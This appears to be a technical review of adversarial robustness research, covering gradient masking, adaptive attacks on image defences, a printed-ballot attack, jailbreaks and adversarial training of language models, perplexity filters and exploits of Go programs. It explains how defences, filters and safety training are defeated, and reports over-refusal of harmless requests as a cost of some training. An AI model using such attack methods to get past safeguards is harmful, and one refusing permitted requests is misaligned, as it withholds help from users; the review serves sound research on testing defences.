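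Certified methods give some idea of what an efficient detector can achieve. Tramèr compares a classifier with a reasonably fast detector on CIFAR-10. The classifier has a certified accuracy of 39% for perturbations of up to 4/255, and the detector has 37% at 8/255. The detector thus handles perturbations twice as large with nearly the same accuracy, as the theorem suggests.

The proof also needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches, such as stickers, are usually measured by the area they cover, a measure that does not obey it. The theorem is about altered versions of normal inputs, so it sets no limit on how well a detector could recognise disguised inputs of an unfamiliar kind, like those in the tests of ROSS.

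## Why do defences that pass their own tests fail against informed attackers?

Many of the broken detectors and sanitisation rules had passed the tests their designers chose. Defences that try to classify altered images correctly have a similar record. Some only stop the test attack from finding adversarial examples that still exist. Others resist the perturbations in their threat model, but real attackers can use different ones.

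### Gradient masking

As described earlier, training can cause gradient masking, in which an attack fails only because the gradient is useless. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which the design of a defence can also cause it, and how an attacker can get round each one:

- Shattered gradients occur when the defence includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding each pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero. The attacker can run the defence as designed but ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. The rounded image is close to the original, so the resulting direction is only slightly wrong.
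- Random gradients occur when the defence changes the image or the network at random for each prediction. The gradient from one run may then be useless for the next, but the attacker can average the gradients from many runs.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when the defence puts the image through a long loop of network evaluations, which makes the gradient a product of many factors. If each of 50 rounds halves it, it shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

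Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from a leading 2018 conference whose designers claimed white-box robustness but had not proved it. Seven relied on gradient masking. Within each paper's own threat model, the new attacks reduced the accuracy of six of these to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh to 55%. These figures are for each method alone, without the adversarial training that some designers had added. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences without masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to what they had reported.

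### An attack with no limit

A simple check for masking is to remove the limit on the perturbation. An attacker who can set every pixel to any value could replace the image with one from another class, so accuracy should fall to zero, and if it does not, the attack is failing.

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that attacks can fail even against networks with no defence. They trained six classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. With no limit on the perturbation, one of them, a ResNet-20, still labelled 16.6% of the images correctly under PGD and 64.4% under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

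The cause was numerical rounding. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the class scores is the predicted probabilities minus the target probabilities. For one image, the two class scores were 49.2 and −48.6, which gives the wrong label a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The computer rounded this to zero and the correct label's probability to 1, so the gradient was zero and gave the attack no direction. For a similar image with scores of 18.5 and −18.1, the wrong label's probability was about 10⁻¹⁶, so the gradient was tiny but not zero. An ℓ∞ attack can still use such a small gradient because it needs only the sign.

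Mahmood and colleagues fixed the attack by replacing cross-entropy with the gap between the two class scores, whose gradient doesn't vanish when the network is confident. The table shows accuracy under APGD for two versions of the ResNet-20, one trained only on clear images and one trained on ambiguous marks as well.

| Training images and attack loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
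| With ambiguous marks, cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With ambiguous marks, score gap | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear images only, cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear images only, score gap | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

The network trained with ambiguous marks had no robustness at these budgets, although its measured accuracy rose as the budget grew. The network trained on clear images failed the unlimited test even more obviously, yet it resisted fairly large perturbations. Failing the test therefore shows that the attack is not working, but does not indicate how robust the network is.

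Passing this test doesn't show that the attack works well at smaller budgets either. Another classifier in the study, a transformer called Twins, fell to zero accuracy by 8/255 with either loss. At 4/255, however, its accuracy was 24.3% with cross-entropy and 1.1% with the score gap.

Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs. A one-step attack may do better than an iterative one, as with the collapsed single-step networks described earlier. A black-box attack may do better than a white-box one, or random sampling may find adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.

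### Adaptive tests that were not adaptive enough

By 2020, nearly all designers were testing new defences with adaptive attacks, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences to see whether the better tests had made defences more robust. They circumvented all thirteen, and most were no more robust than a baseline model without the defence.

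Breaking these defences required no new techniques. Many designers had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack to their own. Some attacks also maximised a loss that was a poor measure of success, so even reaching its highest possible value might not have changed the predicted label.

One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, masks gradients on purpose. It keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the input change which outputs are kept, so the network's predictions change abruptly and its gradients are useless to an attacker. When a loss is this hard to differentiate, Tramèr and colleagues sometimes use an attack that needs only the network's outputs.

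Other defences require different attacks. To evade a detector, for example, an attacker can alter an image so that its internal features match those of a normal image from another class. Tramèr and colleagues found no single strategy that would have worked against all thirteen defences, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Relying on one fixed attack also creates a selection effect, because designers who try many versions of a defence and keep the one that scores best tend to end up with one on which that attack happens to fail.

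Tramèr and colleagues found that a new defence combined with adversarial training was often less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives an example where the attacker can set a few pixels to any value. For two networks trained against a gradient-based attack, that attack failed on 75–84% of the test images, while a random search failed on only 35–61%. The networks' gradients were misleading, since the pixels ranked highest by gradient tended to be worse choices for the attacker.

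The random search did better because it kept only the changes that helped, whereas the gradient-based attack accepted every step. The paper combines the two by using the gradient to suggest changes and the loss to decide whether to keep them. In 17 of 18 tests, this single attack was either stronger than a standard ensemble of three attacks or within one percentage point of it. It used 3 units of computation per image, while the ensemble used up to 7.

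### What AutoAttack adds and what it misses

AutoAttack is fixed too, but its four attacks fail in different circumstances. It runs them in turn and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds:

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss sets its own step size, so a designer cannot weaken the test by choosing a bad one.
2. APGD with the difference of logits ratio uses the gap between the correct label's score and the best other score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If a network's scores are 10, 4 and 1, with the correct label first, the ratio is 6/9. Multiplying all the scores by ten, which can mask the cross-entropy gradient as described earlier, leaves the ratio unchanged.
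3. FAB looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary instead of the highest loss within a budget.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes randomly chosen square regions of the image and keeps the changes that help.

(The ratio needs at least three labels, so Mahmood and colleagues used only its numerator for their two-label task.)

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, which they designed. In all but one case they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

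AutoAttack can still miss many adversarial examples. Talluri cites a later attack that was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models, and evidence that even TRADES can mask gradients with some training settings. He also describes defences that use a diffusion model to remove the perturbation before classification. These seemed robust until researchers computed the gradient correctly through the whole process and sampled its randomness properly. These failures don't affect the certificates from randomised smoothing, even when the smoothing uses a diffusion model, because the certificates don't depend on any attack.

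Another weakness of AutoAttack is that it tests only one budget at a time. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the shortest perturbation that changes each image's label, so its results give an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget. If the shortest perturbations it finds for four images have lengths of 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5, the estimated robust accuracy is 75% at a budget of 0.3 and 25% at a budget of 1.

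In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) run a large pool of minimum-norm attacks and keep the smallest perturbation they find for each image. They then build a smaller ensemble that comes close to this result by repeatedly allocating computation to the attack with the largest gain per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass.

The ensembles were compared with AutoAttack on 13 defences that had not been used to build them. With ℓ2 perturbations and 4,000 queries, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566 queries, on 12 of the 13. With ℓ∞ perturbations, it did so on at most ten. Changing the ℓ2 perturbation budget on CIFAR-10 moved 17 defences by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking, so a leaderboard at one budget is a poor guide to rankings at others.

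This approach shows how closely a test that needs little computation matches the result of the whole pool. But a defence that defeats every attack in the pool would look robust even if an attack designed for it could succeed, so the approach does not replace testing with such an attack.

### Does reinforcement learning make classifiers robust?

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows why these checks are still necessary. It describes image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning, where the network picks a label partly at random and gets a reward if it is right. Compared with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, this method raised a small network's accuracy under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 7 from 5.0% to 55.8%, while lowering its clean accuracy by only about two points.

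Other tests suggest that the reinforcement-learning network's apparent robustness to PGD comes from gradient masking. A black-box attack using adversarial examples made for the ordinary network reduced its accuracy to 8.3%, far lower than PGD run on the network itself. After the full AutoAttack, the two networks had almost the same accuracy, 12.0% for reinforcement learning and 11.6% for ordinary training. The reinforcement-learning network's gradients were also small during PGD and tended to point in slightly opposite directions from one step to the next.

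The results for different norms seem to show that the ℓ2 attack missed many perturbations that would have fooled the network. With an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 4.2%. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ perturbation of this size has an ℓ2 length of at most 16/255 × √3,072, or 3.48, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 3.5 could use it too. The true accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 3.5 should therefore be no higher than 4.2%, but the accuracy measured with PGD was 65.5%.

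Zou and colleagues accept that the adversarial examples still exist and are only harder to find by following gradients. They see a practical benefit in this, because attackers would need more sophisticated methods than standard PGD. The benefit seems small, because an attacker could train an ordinary network and reuse the adversarial examples made for it against the defended one. Training an ordinary network took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor in Zou and colleagues' experiments.

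Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training may add some real robustness. The combined network was 32.4% accurate under AutoAttack, compared with 19.6% for adversarial training alone. On adversarial examples made for the ordinary network, it was 30.9% accurate, compared with 9.5%. However, reinforcement learning used 20 times as many passes through the data, and Zou and colleagues did not try an attack designed for networks trained this way.

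### Automated testing and AI agents

Talluri's AUTO-ART software automates more of the testing. It checks for gradient masking before running computationally intensive attacks, chooses from more than 50 attacks, and reports the worst result across several kinds of perturbation. Talluri says that 92% of the configurations it flagged had masked gradients, but that figure doesn't measure how many masked defences the software missed. Its quick screening score measures how well a network's features separate the classes. The research behind the score covered only convolutional networks, so the score may not work for transformers.

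Software like this still chooses from a list of existing attacks. An AI agent could in principle read a defence's code and design a new attack for it, a step that Tramèr and colleagues thought nobody could automate. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark, measures how well language-model agents can do this.

Talluri reports that the best agent succeeded on 75% of simplified, exercise-like tasks but only 13% of tasks with real research code. A stronger language model succeeded on 54% of the exercise-like tasks and 21% of those with real code. Real code is harder partly because it depends on complicated libraries and particular software versions. So agents could already automate some adaptive attacks in 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but an agent's failure to break a defence was weak evidence that the defence worked.

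### Attacks outside the threat model

Even a thorough test covers only the perturbations in its threat model. For example, a network trained only on small ℓ∞ perturbations is not trained on the much larger changes to single values that an ℓ2 budget allows. Athalye and colleagues cite evidence that training only on ℓ∞ adversarial examples gives limited protection under other norms. Scionis and colleagues warn that networks robust to changes spread across the whole image may be much less robust to large changes to a few pixels.

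Robustness to many attacks at once is much harder to achieve. Talluri describes MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing, even where their average accuracy had improved. This is possible because an attacker cannot influence random guesses, which ignore the image. But the result depends on the strengths included, because a large enough perturbation can defeat any accurate classifier.

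Some attacks do not need to be small. Mahmood and colleagues describe earlier research in which printed spectacle frames fooled face recognition systems. The frames covered about 6% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. If they changed each colour value they covered by half the brightness range, the perturbation would have an ℓ2 length of about 48, far beyond the certified radius of 1 in the earlier ImageNet results. People can see the frames but have no reason to find a pair of glasses suspicious.

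Printing and scanning can also weaken an attack. In the ballot study, the attacker prints the ballots and alters the empty bubbles so that the classifier reads them as filled. At 16/255, the digital versions fooled all six classifiers every time. After printing and scanning, a support vector machine still got every altered bubble wrong, and the transformer CaiT got only 13.6% right. Accuracy was 84.4% for Twins, 96.2% for the ResNet-20 and 100% for the other two. The attacks did not account for the printer's noise or the software used to remove it, so a better-informed attacker might do more damage. Mahmood and colleagues know of no real voting machine that uses any of these classifiers.

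Even a low success rate could change a close election. Suppose 45% of voters choose candidate A, 43% choose candidate B and 12% leave the race blank. An attacker alters B's bubble on every ballot, and 10% of the altered bubbles register as votes. B gains 1.2 percentage points from the blank ballots. Some of A's ballots now appear to contain two votes, and if 30% of the voters affected submit them anyway, A loses about 1.3 points. B then wins by 44.2% to about 43.7%, although the classifier has a robust accuracy of 90%. (Mahmood and colleagues give a similar example, but their vote shares and blank ballots add up to only 93%.)

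## Do these methods work for language models and game-playing programs?

Adversarial training makes language models and Go programs harder to attack, but neither has become reliably robust. Attackers in both settings have no natural limit on what they can change, since a prompt can contain any text and a Go opponent can play any legal move.

### What changes with text

A language model reads text as tokens and repeatedly predicts the next one. An attacker cannot change a token such as "bank" slightly, the way they could make a pixel slightly brighter, so they cannot move from one prompt to another in small gradient steps. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that the automated searches used instead are so inefficient that they are almost random, and that people still find stronger attacks than these searches do. This also hinders defenders, because adversarial training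 needs a fast way to find bad inputs.

There is also no agreed measure of a small change. The number of changed tokens is a poor guide to the change in meaning, since adding one "not" reverses a sentence's meaning and a paraphrase can preserve it while changing every token. The most studied attacks are jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce harmful content its developers trained it to refuse. The model should refuse whatever the prompt looks like, so researchers usually set no perturbation budget.

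Finally, the output is open-ended, so there is no single correct label to check it against. Researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that these judges make mistakes, and that a defence using a similar model as a filter can get a nearly perfect score because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers. A model that refused every request would also look perfectly safe, so tests have to measure usefulness as well.

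Adaptive attacks defeated most of the image defences that researchers retested. Rando and colleagues report that the first evaluations of some language-model defences were also too optimistic, and they warn in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) that research on language models may repeat the cycle of flawed defences and corrected evaluations seen with images.

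### Continuous adversarial training

Inside a language model, text is no longer discrete. An embedding matrix converts each token into a vector, which can change by any small amount. Continuous adversarial training perturbs these vectors using PGD instead of searching for words. It needs a set of harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a safe one. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, describe a version that works as follows:

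1. Convert a harmful request into vectors.
2. Use PGD to find the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely, changing each token's vector by at most ε in the ℓ2 norm.
3. Keep the perturbation in place and adjust the model's parameters to make the safe answer more likely and the harmful one less likely.
4. Train on ordinary questions and answers too, so that the model stays useful.

With E(x) for the request's vectors and δ for the perturbation, training minimises the average of

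−α log [p(safe answer | E(x) + δ) / p(harmful answer | E(x) + δ)] − log p(good answer | ordinary prompt),

where α sets the weight of the safety term.

The perturbed vectors generally do not match any real token, and replacing one token with another may change the vector by much more than ε. Robustness to small changes in the vectors therefore does not guarantee robustness to prompts that a person could type, so it is not obvious why the method works.

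### The embedding matrix

Fu and Wang look for an explanation in a much simpler model, a linear transformer. Its prompt contains N solved examples of a linear regression problem, and it has to predict the output for a new input. Training perturbs the examples' embeddings by up to ε, but the attacker in the test changes the original inputs of the last M examples by up to ρ each. Ignoring constants, Fu and Wang prove that the expected squared error under attack is at most

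(1 + Mρ²/N²) × (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

plus a term that does not shrink. The σ values are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions.

A larger ε increases the denominator, which is their explanation of why perturbing embeddings protects against changes to the input itself. But the singular values are those of the trained matrix and may also depend on ε, so the formula alone does not prove that the bound falls as ε grows.

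The bound also favours singular values of similar size. If there are two, both equal to 1, and ε is 0.05, the fraction is about 2. If they are 2 and 0.5, it is about 257. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to the training objective,

β × [(σ₁ − σ̄)² + … + (σ_d − σ̄)²],

where σ̄ is the average singular value. The penalty is 0 for the first pair and 1.125β for the second. The theorem covers training without this penalty, so whether it helps is a question for experiments.

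Fu and Wang tested six models with 2–8 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests, using six attacks. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the attacks. The win rate measures usefulness as how often a judging model preferred the tested model's answers to ordinary instructions over those of an older reference model, after correcting for length.

| Model | Attack success: original | Continuous training | With penalty | Win rate: original | Continuous training | With penalty |
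|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

(The paper gives two values for one of the Qwen results with the penalty. Using the other would lower its average to 8.1%.)

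Continuous adversarial training clearly works against these attacks, but it made every model less useful, and Mistral-7B's win rate fell by 75 points. Fu and Wang conclude that the penalty improves the trade-off between robustness and usefulness. The penalty gave much better win rates on Vicuna and Mistral, and fewer successful attacks on Llama-2 and Qwen. But with the penalty, Llama-3.1 and Gemma had slightly lower average robustness and were also less useful, Llama-3.1 by 16 points.

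It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. Fu and Wang set α to 0.5 without the penalty and 0.1 with it, and a lighter safety term alone could preserve usefulness. Varying β between 0.2 and 1 had no consistent effect on the two models they tried. The penalty increased training time by 9% to 36%.

### Giving hard examples more weight

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, keep the perturbations the same but change how training combines the losses. Their method, WARDEN, is a form of distributionally robust optimisation. It minimises the worst average loss over all reweightings of the training examples that stay within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence of equal weights. In practice, each example gets a weight proportional to

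exp(loss / τ),

where a smaller τ concentrates training on the hardest examples. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3. The last one gets 29% of the weight if τ is 10 and 71% if τ is 1. WARDEN either learns τ along with the model or recalculates it for every batch.

Zhang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on 40 harmful requests with four kinds of attack, and found that the recalculated version reduced the average attack success rate from 10.0% to 5.8%. Most of the reduction came from one automated attack, which succeeded on 7 requests instead of 13. Allowing larger reweightings eventually made the model less robust. They attribute this to training concentrating on too few examples.

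Some of the gains came with more refusals of harmless requests. On Llama-3-8B, the version that learns τ reduced attack success from 6.3% to zero, but the share of simple, harmless questions the model answered fell from 100% to 65%. Recalculating τ kept that share at 100%, with an attack success rate of 4.5%. The drop was larger on Zephyr-7B when Zhang and colleagues added WARDEN to a variant of continuous training that uses no ordinary conversations. Attack success fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, while the share of harmless questions answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless describe such over-refusal as an occasional exception.

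Llama-2-7B is the only model that both papers tested. The singular-value penalty reduced the success rate of the strongest automated attack from 23.6% to 15.6%, and WARDEN reduced the same attack's success rate from 32.5% to 20.0%. The requests and training settings differed, so these results do not show which method is better.

The two papers also differ widely on how much continuous training harms a model's performance. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it lowered Mistral-7B's score on a standard set of exam questions only from 54.4% to 53.6%. Fu and Wang used a later version of the same model, and its win rate collapsed. Their training settings also differed, but the contrast suggests that a model can score almost as well on exam questions even when its longer answers have become much worse.

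### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal state at one of its intermediate layers instead of the embeddings. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the objective for a text classifier as

loss(x) + λ × max over H′ of loss(x; H′),

where H′ can be any internal state within ε of the one the text normally produces. PGD can search this space efficiently, but eight steps still take about two-thirds of the training computation.

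He and colleagues reduce this by running PGD on a smaller copy of the model, without the quarter of its neurons that seem least important to the loss, and applying the perturbation to the full model. They also freeze the original parameters and train only a small correction to the internal state, which amounts to 0.0118% of the parameters. Together these changes reduce the computation per update by 29.6%, with what they call a moderate drop in robustness.

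Applying the correction only to the last token left the classifier vulnerable, because the next layer combines information from earlier tokens that are still perturbed. Correcting a stretch of tokens at the end of the text worked much better, as long as the correction was not in one of the model's last layers.

### Harmless changes to a prompt

Most users do not attack a model, but they make typing errors and phrase the same question in different ways. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of defences and tests, reports that minor changes to the input can sharply reduce performance. It also calls for research on combinations of changes, such as a noisy prompt on an unfamiliar subject.

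The training methods above address this only indirectly. MixAT, which combines continuous training with changes to the actual words, trains on reworded requests, but these are harmful requests that the model is meant to refuse consistently. Zhang and colleagues' tests of usefulness cover knowledge, reasoning and willingness to answer, but not whether a model still answers correctly when a question contains a typing error or gives the same information in a different order. A low attack success rate is therefore not evidence that a model's answers to ordinary questions are stable under such changes.

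AugMix suggests the more direct approach of training on several wordings of the same question and penalising differences between the answers. As with images, the changes would probably have to vary widely. Training should also include changes that alter the answer, such as an added "not", so that the model doesn't learn to ignore them.

### Filters for improbable text

Outlier detection has a natural score for text, because a language model already assigns a probability to every token. Perplexity summarises these probabilities for a text of T tokens:

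perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T).

A text's perplexity is 20 if each token has a probability of 1/20, and 5,000 if each has a probability of 1/5,000. A filter could reject the second text as gibberish.

Such a filter can catch many automated attacks because, as Rando and colleagues note, current search methods typically produce gibberish. It is much less useful against fluent prompts, such as those written by people or other language models. Two of Fu and Wang's six attacks use prompts of this kind, and they succeeded in 15–64% of attempts on the original models.

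False alarms are likely to come from harmless but improbable text, such as computer code, lists of names, badly misspelt questions and languages that were rare in the model's training data. A short improbable passage has little effect on the average for a long prompt, so a filter may need to score short sections separately, which gives it more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags one harmless section in 1,000, and the errors are independent, it will flag about 2% of harmless prompts with 20 sections.

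### Go programs

In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory. Leading programs learn mainly by playing against themselves and are far stronger than any human. But researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97% of games, even though amateurs can beat that opponent. The opponent won by exploiting KataGo's poor evaluation of groups of stones that form a ring.

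In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. They expected Go to be a favourable case, partly because a program can resist an unusual opponent without getting worse at ordinary play. To search for the worst case, they trained a new opponent against a fixed copy of the program. This opponent could see how the program's network responds to any position, but not the network's parameters.

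KataGo's developer had already tried one of the defences by starting a small share of the training games from hand-written positions containing rings. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new opponents. One of them, trained with 6% as much computation as the program itself, found a weakness unrelated to rings.

The second defence was repeated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, the program played 18% of its games against the current attacker and the rest against itself, until it stopped improving against that attacker. The attacker then trained against the improved program. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

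The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points on the board, with a transformer. This tested whether the type of network caused the weakness.

The table shows how often new opponents won. Visits measure how much the defended program searches before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman with 64 visits.

| Defence | Visits | New opponent's win rate |
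|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 (weakness unrelated to rings) | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 (rings) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 (rings) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained opponent | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained opponent | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

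More search by the defended program often helps. After nine rounds of training, the separately trained opponent almost never won at 4,096 visits. However, that opponent had used less than 5% as much computation as the defended program. The final attacker, which had used 26% as much, still won 42% of games at a much higher search level.

After nine rounds the program could beat all the earlier attackers, but new ones still won with slightly different rings. People handle these variations just as easily, so the program seems to have learned the particular attacks rather than the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly responsible, because a program that plays only copies of itself has little reason to explore such positions.

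Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help. *ResTNet* (2024) uses this design and reports a significant reduction in the ring attacker's average success rate from 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe a hybrid of this kind as more robust but still vulnerable.

They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of two such methods in the fighting game *Street Fighter*. Both generally produced players that were harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent. But a newly trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against players trained by every method.

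Targeted interference can also become more harmful, relative to random interference, as a game gets larger. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies programs trained by self-play when an adversary removes some of their possible moves. In small poker games, removing deliberately chosen moves did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a game with 5,531. Further training did not help the programs recover.
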